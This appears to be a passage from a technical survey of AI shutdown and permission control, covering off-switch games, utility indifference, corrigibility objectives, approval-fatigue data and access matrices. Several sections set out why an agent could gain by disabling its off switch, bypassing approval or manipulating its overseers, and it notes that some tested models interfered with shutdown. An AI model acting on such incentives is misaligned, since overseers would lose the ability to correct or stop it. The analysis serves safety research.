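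From left to right, the proof shows that both properties still hold after the change. Vigilance holds by assumption. Obedience holds because do(H = 0) overrides whatever the human's new habits would have produced, and because U comes after S and so can't affect S. The argument for the central result, without its final step, which requires caution, then gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. An agent that has made itself indispensable can therefore still be non-obstructive.

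To prove the other direction, Carey and Everitt take a policy that fails and construct a change of mind that exposes the failure. If the agent would ignore a shutdown request in some situation, they have the human make the request in exactly that situation and assign a utility of −α to continuing to run after a request. If the human sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown, they leave the requests unchanged and assign −α to continuing to run when shutdown is needed. Because the failure has positive probability and the value of shutdown does not depend on α, a large enough α makes E[U] less than E[U₀].

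The problem with the manipulate-invert chatbot appears if the user instead simply wants it to do as they say. If the user values obedience at 1 and disobedience at −1, Carey and Everitt report an expected utility of −1 for the chatbot's policy, which does the opposite of every request, and 0 for permanent shutdown, which happens to match half of them. So a shutdown aligned agent can serve people well as long as it is right about their interests, yet leave them no way to overrule it when their wishes change.

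### How much the definition asks for

Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, U, which nobody knows how to write down. Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any given reward subject to the three conditions, so almost by definition it returns a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. But it has to check vigilance and caution against U. A developer who had U could simply build an agent that maximises it, whereas a corrigible agent was supposed to be safe even when its developers got the utility function wrong.

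Carey and Everitt suggest several approximations. AI advisers could support vigilance by debating a plan's merits in front of the human. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could stand in for caution. Other methods, such as utility indifference, change the agent's incentives, but they satisfy the definition only under strong assumptions. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short. An operator can at least get evidence about caution by rehearsing a shutdown, for example by stopping the shop's agent for a day and counting the orders that go wrong.

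The definition of obedience doesn't mention utility, but it does depend on a definition of shutdown. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and stopping an agent that has handed its work to other agents could achieve nothing.

The requirement of probability one is strict because α in the proof can be arbitrarily large. If an agent ignores one request in a million, there is some conceivable harm for which that is too many. An actual shop can lose only so much, and with a limit on the loss a weaker guarantee survives. (The following bound extends the proof of the central result and is not in Carey and Everitt's paper.) Suppose that when shutdown has the higher expected utility, running on costs at most D more than shutting down. Let v be the probability that shutdown was better and the human failed to request it, and let q be the probability that shutdown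 was better, the human requested it and the agent failed to stop. Then

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] − (v + q)D.

Good enforcement can make q very small. It does nothing about v, which depends on human attention.

### From shutdown to permissions

Carey and Everitt deal only with shutdown, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. Their definitions also work for a permission, though they don't apply them to one themselves. For the shop's write access, H = 0 would mean that the operator refuses or withdraws it, and S = 0 would mean that no write reaches the production database. The agent keeps running either way.

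The proof of the central result needs no changes, because it uses only the three conditions and the order of the variables. The agent benefits the shop if the operator refuses access whenever writing has the lower expected utility, every refusal takes effect, and the shop does acceptably when the agent can't write. The non-obstruction theorem carries over in the same way. A gate between the agent and the database can secure obedience under the assumptions listed for it earlier.

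However, caution becomes more demanding because U₀ now includes everything a running agent does without write access, such as mailing customers, spending money or looking for another way into the database. For example, in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary.

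Vigilance also becomes harder because the operator has many more decisions to make. An operator might consider shutdown once a day, but may have to decide on a permission for every action the agent proposes. In the model, each permission decision is a separate problem, with D₁ representing everything the agent has done so far.

The proof guarantees less for a spending limit, because the limit can take many values. If the operator sets the limit to 0 whenever spending has a lower expected utility than not spending, the shop does at least as well as it would with no spending. But it may still do much worse than it would with a better limit.

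### How often people refuse harmful actions

Coding agents commonly ask for approval before they run a command, so there is now a fair amount of data on how users respond. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of how vigilant users are, because most requests are probably harmless and a vigilant user would accept them too.

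The 2026 announcement describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The danger was visible in the prompt, so these approvals look like lapses of vigilance rather than the result of missing information.

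The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for a product, an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which agents tried to do more than they were supposed to. Participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw in prompts (40.3%), and those in an automatic mode approved 142 of 308 (46.1%). Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 133 of 199 (66.8%), but they saw prompts only for actions that their policies had marked as "ask", so the figure doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless. Overall, in an initial randomised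 sample of 94 people, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group.

The bound above converts such rates into expected losses. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 would wipe the shop's order table, at a cost of 100,000 dollars. If the operator catches 13.6% of such prompts, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected loss is 8.64 dollars per prompt. With the 40.3% approval rate from the preregistered experiment, it is 4.03 dollars. At 200 prompts a day, the shop's expected daily loss is about 800 to 1,700 dollars, even if the gate works perfectly.

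### Fatigue, speed and volume

The decline from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for a similar decline over longer periods in 11,429 reviews of agent-written code changes by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which the paper attributes to a growing queue rather than closer reading.

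Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' changes because they learned that the code was good, though some of the data count against this. The approval rate rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with calendar time, the typical size of the changes stayed flat, and approval of human-written changes fell in the same repositories. Still, approval rates can't show whether the additional approvals were mistakes.

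People also approve actions without seeing what those actions would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

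Carey and Everitt's definition treats these two problems differently. A user who approves an opaque command may count as perfectly vigilant if such commands do more good than harm on average, but the theorem guarantees only a benefit on average. With automatic approval, H is fixed at "continue", so the user can't be vigilant about any action that turns out to need a refusal. Automatic approval is common. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

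Some users monitor the agent instead of approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The longest runs lasted over forty minutes. Interrupting can redirect a long task that is going wrong, but it would have come too late to save PocketOS's database.

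Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that the problem gets worse with use. Agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and people who rely on automation lose the skills they would need to step in. If this is right, v rises the longer the agent works well, so an operator cannot measure it once and treat it as constant. They recommend adding deliberate points of friction, rotating reviewers, and training people to recognise fatigue.

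### Asking less often, and making mistakes cheaper

One response is to ask for approval at fewer, better-chosen points. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the options. A system can ask before each action, at checkpoints, or once for a whole plan. It can also run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and ask only when an action would reach outside it, as OpenAI's Codex does.

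There is some evidence that people engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. And approving a plan controls the agent only if something forces the agent to follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

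Asking less often probably helps, but perhaps not enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect. Reviewing actions in batches has a similar weakness. An agent's code change is already a batch of many small edits, and *Habituation at the Gate* found rising approval and fewer comments in reviews of such changes.

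Having a classifier approve actions avoids fatigue, since auto mode's blocking rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. But the classifier still falls well short of catching violations with probability one. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

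Making actions reversible lowers D, the cost of a missed refusal, so the operator doesn't have to be as vigilant. If the shop can restore its order table from a backup for 500 dollars, the expected loss at the testers' rate falls from 8.64 dollars per prompt to about 4 cents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends checkpoints and rollback so that developers don't have to catch every problem beforehand. It also proposes that low-risk actions proceed automatically, risky ones need approval, and some remain forbidden. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable and ask for extra confirmation when it isn't. The shop could then let the agent correct stock levels freely and reserve the operator's attention for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing every customer.

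## Designing an agent that leaves its off switch alone

Carey and Everitt's theorem covers only agents that obey a shutdown request, and it doesn't explain why an agent would obey one. Many goals give an agent a reason not to. Suppose the shop's agent expects to do work worth 100 units if it keeps running and nothing if someone stops it, and it puts the chance of being stopped at 5%. It expects 95 units if it leaves its off switch alone, and 99 if it can spend 1 unit of effort to disable the switch. The agent therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death. Stuart Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation follows in the same way from most goals.

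Philosophers dispute how general the argument is. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, discusses an objection by Gallow, who concluded that an agent with randomly selected desires has no better than even odds of promoting its own survival. Clark replies that the argument doesn't need a survey of possible desires, because an early shutdown makes any goal less likely to be achieved if the goal takes time and needs the agent to stay in operation. But some goals don't need the agent itself, so an agent that has handed its task to a sub-agent, for example, loses little by stopping.

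The corrigible agent that Soares and colleagues described in 2015 would behave differently. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their criteria for corrigibility as follows:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not stop humans from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause anyone to press it.
- Any sub-agents or successors it builds also respect shutdown commands.
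- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

A design can easily meet some of these requirements at the expense of others. A large reward for being shut down would make the agent comply, but it would also give the agent an incentive to cause its own shutdown, which it could do by behaving alarmingly. An agent that never does anything follows every rule about the button but is useless.

### Deferring to someone who knows better

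In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed an agent that tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The agent is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. The human knows which it is but makes the wrong choice with probability e. The options are then worth:

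- acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4;
- switching off: 0;
- waiting: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

If the human never errs, waiting is worth 8, because the human allows every good action and stops every bad one. If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e. Acting without waiting is worth 4, so the agent defers as long as e is below 1/3. Above that, it does better by ignoring the human.

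Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version for a human who never errs. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The proof is the same as for the result that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker, since the agent learns from the human's choice whether the action is good. The agent must also believe that the choice depends on the action's value. If it thinks the human presses the switch at random, waiting is worth some fraction of 4, and acting at once is at least as good.

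The agent has less reason to defer as it learns. The table repeats the calculation for an agent that has become more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | The agent defers if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | never, if the human errs at all |

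The last row illustrates the paper's corollary that an agent certain of the human's preferences defers only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the agent estimates the human's utility from what the human communicates. If the human's rationality is limited, the agent can defer only if it is uncertain. The 2025 paper therefore warns against building agents on machine-learning models that don't account for their uncertainty.

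An agent is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the off switch is meant for agents that are wrongly confident, and they behave exactly like agents that are rightly confident.

The two kinds of human error also affect the agent's decision differently. Let f be the share of good actions that the human wrongly refuses and g the share of bad actions that the human wrongly approves. In the original example, waiting is worth 8(1 − f) − 4g, so the agent defers if 2f + g is less than 1. If the human approves everything (f = 0, g = 1), the agent is indifferent between waiting and acting. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. With such a human, the agent would defer only if the human also refused fewer than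 6.8% of the good actions. Inattentive approval therefore harms the human directly and also removes most of the agent's reason to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more lenient model, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

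σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here C is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess, and S measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's value. If the human's choice is unrelated to that value, the agent loses |μ| on average each time it is overruled. The other term is what the agent gains because the choice is related to the value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts the same situation in standard game-theoretic form. Nature draws the action's value from a probability distribution, and the human sees the value while the agent knows only the distribution.

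A designer might try to keep the agent deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the example, suppose the action is good with probability 0.98, the human errs 10% of the time, and the designer has fixed the agent's belief at 0.8. The agent waits, even though at the true probability waiting is worth 8.78 and acting is worth 9.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from exaggerating its uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

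They also name a limitation of the game, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information about the human's utility. An agent with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

This game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Even with a perfectly rational human and an agent that has exactly the same goal, the best joint plan in some cases has the agent bypass the off switch.

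In their main example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
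| System is 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| System is 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. The human refuses on 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and approves on 2.0, where the average is +2, so the expected payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs the code for 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for 2.0, the human still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, but the only mistake left is the harmless failure. The expected payoff rises to 7/4, and no other plan does as well.

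Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything the agent knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the agent knows everything the human knows. However, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits when the human can see only the first digit. When the human can see the whole version number, the best plan has the agent run one of the two kinds of code without asking, which raises the payoff from 1 to 4/3. This can happen because waiting is also a signal. If the agent waits only with certain code, the human can tell from its waiting which code it has, and better information for the human can change which signal is most useful.

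Letting the agent communicate solves the problem if it can report everything it has seen, because the human then knows at least as much as the agent. In the file example, the agent would say which code it has, the human would approve only the two good combinations, and the agent would always wait, giving a payoff of 2. Communication is less reliable when the agent can send only a limited set of messages. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. An operator who wants the agent to defer should therefore ask for complete reports, but these may be too long for a person to read when the agent has gone through thousands of files.

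### Agents that see no value in being corrected

The argument for deference treats the human's decision as free information, so it fails for an agent that doesn't consider that information worth having. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) objects that an AI agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn the human's actual preferences. The proof excludes both possibilities by assuming that the agent is a standard rational decision-maker and that the human's choice reveals whether the action is good.

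Clark's paper calls an agent's goal *settled* if the agent sees no corrective value in human intervention, either as evidence about the goal or as a way of catching its own mistakes. An agent could be sure of its goal and still welcome oversight because it expects to make errors. For an agent with a settled goal, the possibility of intervention brings only an expected loss, d = vL, where v is the probability that humans intervene and L is the average loss from an intervention.

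The agent can accept this cost, or it can try to reduce it by making itself indispensable, by influencing the people who might intervene, or by removing them. Clark compares each response with acceptance by the formula

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the probability that the response works, Δ the part of the cost it saves, c the effort, p the probability that it provokes an intervention, and d′ the loss if it does. Take v = 0.1 and L = 50, so that d = 5. (These numbers are illustrative and not Clark's.) A campaign of influence that succeeds with probability 0.6, saves 3, takes 0.5 in effort and risks a loss of 60 with probability 0.02 has a net value of 1.8 − 0.5 − 1.1 = 0.2, so the agent goes ahead. If the risk of provoking an intervention were 3%, the value would be −0.35 and the agent would accept oversight. The incentive always exists for a settled agent, but whether it leads to anything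 depends on such prices, and better monitoring can change them.

Clark warns that an agent with good intentions can still have an incentive to manipulate the people who can switch it off. An agent whose settled goal is human welfare would defeat its own purpose by harming humanity, but those people are a tiny part of humanity. If ten operators oversee an agent that serves ten million people, and the agent adds up everyone's welfare equally, manipulating the ten barely affects the total. Clark grants that this argument fails on views of welfare that forbid manipulating even one overseer, or that count everyone as worse off when the overseers lose real control. His warning applies to agents whose goal is welfare in some narrow, measurable sense, and he concedes that people dispute whether AI systems have settled goals at all.

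### Making shutdown cost the agent nothing

*Utility indifference*, an older design that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, gives the agent a compensating reward on shutdown, equal to what it expected to gain by carrying on. The agent does not need to value correction. In the example at the start of this section, the agent now gets 100 whether it runs or someone stops it. Disabling the switch would reduce that to 99, so the agent leaves it alone. It has no reason to press the switch itself either, since that also gives 100.

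The agent no longer has an incentive to resist shutdown, but it has no incentive to keep the switch working either. If the cable to the switch comes loose and fixing it would use 2 units, the agent expects 100 without the repair and 98 with it, so it leaves the cable loose. Similarly, if the agent gets its compensation when it stops, whether or not its sub-agents do, it gains nothing by making them obey. And because it is exactly indifferent between keeping the switch and disabling it, even a small side benefit, such as saving 1 unit of electricity, would lead it to disable the switch.

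The utility added for shutdown also has to be exact. If it is 101, the agent gains by getting itself shut down, and if it is 90, part of the old incentive to resist comes back. Soares and colleagues studied this kind of correction in 2015. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it can at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Nayebi adds that indifference does nothing to make an agent honest.

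*Safe interruptibility*, from a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, deals with a problem that arises during learning. If an operator often stops the shop's agent during large stock corrections, the agent may learn that large corrections lead to low rewards and begin to avoid them, or learn to avoid the operator. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily forcing a different policy on the agent. They show that, with limits on how often interruptions happen, certain "off-policy" learning methods still arrive at the policy that would have been best without interruptions. These methods estimate the value of the best continuation even when the agent did something else.

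A safely interruptible agent does not learn to avoid interruptions. But the theorem is about the learning process, and the agent still arrives at the best policy for its reward. If that reward favours disabling the switch once the agent is deployed, safe interruptibility does not remove the incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore call the theorem complementary to their own work on when the best policy lets the human switch the agent off.

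### Having no preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley showed in *The shutdown problem* (2024) why it is hard to do better with an ordinary agent. His requirements match the criteria of Soares and colleagues, except that they don't mention sub-agents. Three theorems show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Clark describes these as mild conditions about discrimination and patience, and notes that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button. This is a problem because patience also makes an agent useful for long projects.

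Most theories of rationality require an agent's preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley proposes dropping this requirement. His agents have preferences between trajectories of the same length but no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent stops.

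Such an agent can choose under uncertainty by comparing its options separately for each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose the shop's agent will either be stopped on day 1 or run for 30 days, and that disabling the switch costs 1 unit.

| Option | Value if stopped on day 1 | Value if it runs 30 days | Chance of a stop on day 1 | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
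| Leave the switch | 3 | 100 | 5% | 95.15 |
| Disable the switch | 2 | 99 | 0.1% | 98.90 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch because doing so makes the long, valuable trajectory more likely. Thornley's agent leaves the switch alone because disabling it is worse by 1 unit whether the trajectory is short or long.

Lacking a preference between a short trajectory and a long one is different from being indifferent between them. A small bonus added to the short trajectory makes an indifferent agent prefer it, while an agent that lacks a preference still has none. Its neutrality therefore doesn't depend on anyone calculating a compensating reward correctly.

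Some weaknesses of utility indifference remain. A repair to the switch that takes 2 units leaves the agent worse off at both lengths, so the agent won't make it unless it has another reason to. If disabling the switch saved a unit, the agent would be better off at both lengths and would disable it. A designer could train the agent to prefer, among trajectories of the same length, those in which the switch works, but the agent would have to learn that preference reliably too. The rule also needs options that leave the same lengths possible. If disabling the switch made a stop on day 1 strictly impossible, there would be nothing to compare at that length, so the proposal relies on no real action ruling out a length completely.

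Clark says that agents like these fall outside his argument, because he assumes complete preferences to represent the agent's goal by a single number. The open question is whether training can produce an agent that has these unusual preferences and keeps them on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### Rewarding the agent for waiting

Nayebi's more direct approach starts from an impossibility result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward satisfies all five criteria of Soares and colleagues across all environments with the following three features. First, switching off gives a reward of 0 for ever. Second, an action called REWIRE permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice the highest reward it could otherwise get per step. If the highest ordinary reward is 10 per step, for example, rewiring gives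 more than 20 per step for ever. Third, some states that humans consider catastrophic give a positive reward.

Much of this depends on how the environments are set up. They contain an action, REWIRE, that gives the agent more reward than the designer can offer, and the agent counts that reward as a real gain. An agent that judged REWIRE by its present goals might have no reason to take it.

Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five objectives and ranks them by weight. The table shows example weights for a task whose value to the human lies between −20 and 20.

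| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or for switching itself off | 1,000 |
| Switch access | minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing | 700 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 | 600 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a set of other measures, compared with doing nothing | 500 |
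| Task | the value of the outcome to the human | 1 |

Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights in this order, B for the largest possible size of the task value, and c for the smallest penalty that the low-impact objective gives to an action with any impact. The weights must decrease down the table and satisfy three gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

With B = 20 and c = 0.1, the weights in the table make waiting the better choice for an agent that is tempted to act without asking. Waiting scores 2 points more on deference, which is worth 2,000 after weighting. The most it could lose on truthfulness, impact and the task together is 1,200 + 500 + 40 = 1,740, so waiting scores at least 260 more overall, whatever the task is. Nayebi's single-step theorem extends this reasoning to the other objectives. Under the theorem, every optimal policy waits whenever it can, leaves the switch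 as it was, says only true things, has the smallest possible impact, and pursues the task within those limits.

The theorem for imperfect agents is more informative. Let ε be the agent's planning error plus four times the largest error in its learned version of the total score. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

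ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the gaps. The bound is linear because every failure costs the agent at least one margin, so an agent whose average shortfall is at most ε can't fail very often. In the example the margins are 260, 660 and 10. If both errors are 0.1, then ε is 0.5 and the probability of failure is at most 5.3%. That may look forgiving, but the total score ranges over about 4,400 points. The learned score would have to be accurate to about one part in 44,000, in every possible situation.

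### What the ranking achieves and what it costs

The designer builds in a large part of the single-step result. The agent waits because the designer gives it 1,000 points for waiting and makes sure that nothing else can outweigh them. The off-switch game at least derives deference from a goal that doesn't mention deference. Nayebi's five objectives are also added up into a single reward. According to Nayebi, the gaps between the weights avoid the impossibility result. It seems at least as important that the sum rewards different things, since an agent that gets most of its score from waiting has much less to gain from its task reward.

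Building deference directly into the agent has benefits. The agent waits no matter how often the human errs or who has the better information, so neither the 1/3 threshold nor the surprising results of Garber and colleagues apply. Truthfulness covers a case that a gate can't, where an agent lies to the operator to gain write access. Nayebi expects the low-impact objective to block statements that are true but steer the human towards something irreversible.

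This design makes the agent wait even when it shouldn't. In the earlier example, if the human errs half the time, waiting is worth 2 units and acting is worth 4, so waiting loses 2 units per decision. The agent also loses points for switching itself off, so an agent that detects a fault in itself has to ask for permission to stop. People have to answer all these requests, and an agent that asks about everything causes approval fatigue. The off-switch game assumes that giving feedback takes no human time or effort, and Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave (2022) showing that its main results depend on this assumption. With an attentive human, waiting is worth 4 units more than acting in the example, so an approval that took more than 4 units of someone's time would not be worthwhile. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi shows that the agent is shutdown instructable in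 Carey and Everitt's sense, which requires assuming vigilance and caution.

The guarantee becomes much weaker over several steps. Nayebi's multi-step theorem uses a discount factor γ, which is how much a reward one step ahead counts compared with a reward now. Each margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. But the third margin is always smaller than α₄, and the gaps make M larger than 4.5α₄. γ must therefore be below 0.1, which means a reward one step ahead must count less than a tenth as much as a reward now. With the weights in the table, γ must be below 0.002. The bound on failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per step. For γ = 0.1 and five steps, this factor is 11,111, so the theorem is informative only for very short tasks or extremely small errors.

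The theorem covers sub-agents by stipulating that each one inherits the objectives of the agent that starts it. If an attacker overwrites those objectives, the guarantee no longer holds, and Nayebi shows that no general procedure can decide whether the altered agent is safe.

### Learning when to ask

An agent that asks only when it matters would take less work to supervise. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study this with an existing agent whose policy they leave unchanged. At each step the agent proposes an action. A control layer then chooses "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes through, so the human cannot override a decision to play. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what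 makes an agent defer when nobody can force it to.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the human never loses when the agent gains by switching from asking to playing. Their incentives must be linked through a shared quantity, called a potential, and the human must not benefit merely from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the layer and the human the same reward, which makes the theorem almost trivial because whatever raises one's reward raises the other's. In the experiments, this shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing.

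In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid after lava has appeared on its usual route. An unsafe step carries a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing carry penalties of 0.1 each, so for a single step, intervening is worthwhile if the chance of stepping into lava is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, and replaced unsafe steps with random safe ones. After about 2,500 rounds of training, violations had fallen from about 15% to zero and the rate of intervention from around 50% to 28.2%, whereas Nayebi's agent would have asked at every step.

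Overman and Bayati also prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither side can do better by changing its own policy while keeping the pair safe. Learning may not find this pair, however. Suppose the agent is about to step into lava, the layer plays and the human trusts. If only the layer switches to asking, it incurs a penalty of 0.1 for asking a human who isn't looking. If only the human switches to overseeing, the human incurs a penalty of 0.1 and the oversight has no effect. Neither gains by changing alone, so this disastrous combination is also an equilibrium. Training escaped it in the experiment, but the general theorem guarantees only that such learning converges to some equilibrium, not necessarily a safe one.

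The shared reward also requires a definition of unsafe actions for every state. A designer who had such a definition for the shop's write access could simply give it to the gate. Learning when to ask is more useful where danger is easy to score in training but hard to write as a rule. Overman and Bayati tested this kind of learning on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock, with one language model deciding when to ask and another playing the human. They leave tests with real people to future work.

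### From theorems to trained models

In tests of language models in 2025 and 2026, many models allowed their own shutdown, while some interfered with it at times. The theorems in this section describe agents by what they maximise or prefer. Nobody can currently determine that for a trained language model, so none of the theorems applies directly to one. Knowing the reward used in training isn't enough, because the model may end up pursuing something else that scored well in training.

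Nayebi's first version, from July 2025, presented the five objectives as the first implementable framework for corrigibility. The workshop version of February 2026 states that the results are not a turn-key solution for current language models, and suggests using them as a guide to what researchers should estimate. The hardest quantity to estimate is probably the largest error in the learned score. The bound holds only if that error is limited for every possible history, including those where the agent has an unusually good opportunity to disable its switch, and testing alone can't establish such a limit.

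## Keeping permissions outside the agent's reach

A permission check that runs outside the agent handles a request the same way regardless of what led the agent to make it, so we can guarantee how the check behaves without estimating what the agent has learned. The guarantee requires an exact record of who may do what, stored where the agent can't alter it. Engineers developed methods for both, called access control, when many people began to share one computer.

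### Writing down who may do what

Access control describes a system by its subjects, objects and rights. Subjects are the people and programs that act, objects are the things they act on, and rights are kinds of access, such as reading or writing. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, arranged them in an *access matrix*, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. On an ordinary day, the shop's matrix looks like this (leaving out the staff's own use of the database):

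| Subject | Production database | r | w | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | | set | set | set | set |
| Security officer | | set to 0 | set to 0 | | set to 0 |
| User | | set to 0 | | lower | |
| Agent | read | | | | |

The value of w is an entry in the matrix, because setting w to 1 adds "write" to the agent's cell for the database. The last four columns therefore record who may change the matrix. The agent's cells in those columns are empty, so it has no right to change its own permissions. Determining whether a series of permitted changes could later fill one of those cells requires a separate proof.

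Naming a right in a cell is not enough to control spending or sub-agents. The right to spend applies only if today's total plus the new amount is at most b. Each new sub-agent adds a row, and someone has to decide which rights it contains.

Systems usually store the matrix in pieces. An *access list* is a column of the matrix. The database keeps a list of subjects and their rights, and checks the identity of whoever makes a request. A *capability* comes from a row, and is an unforgeable ticket for a particular use of a particular object. The database checks only the ticket. Access lists make it easy to see who can reach the database and to remove someone, but they depend on correct identification. Amazon's Kiro agent worked with an engineer's access, so a list that named the engineer would have given the agent access too. With capabilities, the operator can grant only the tickets needed for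 one task, but anyone who obtains a ticket can use it. The access token in the PocketOS case worked much like such a ticket.

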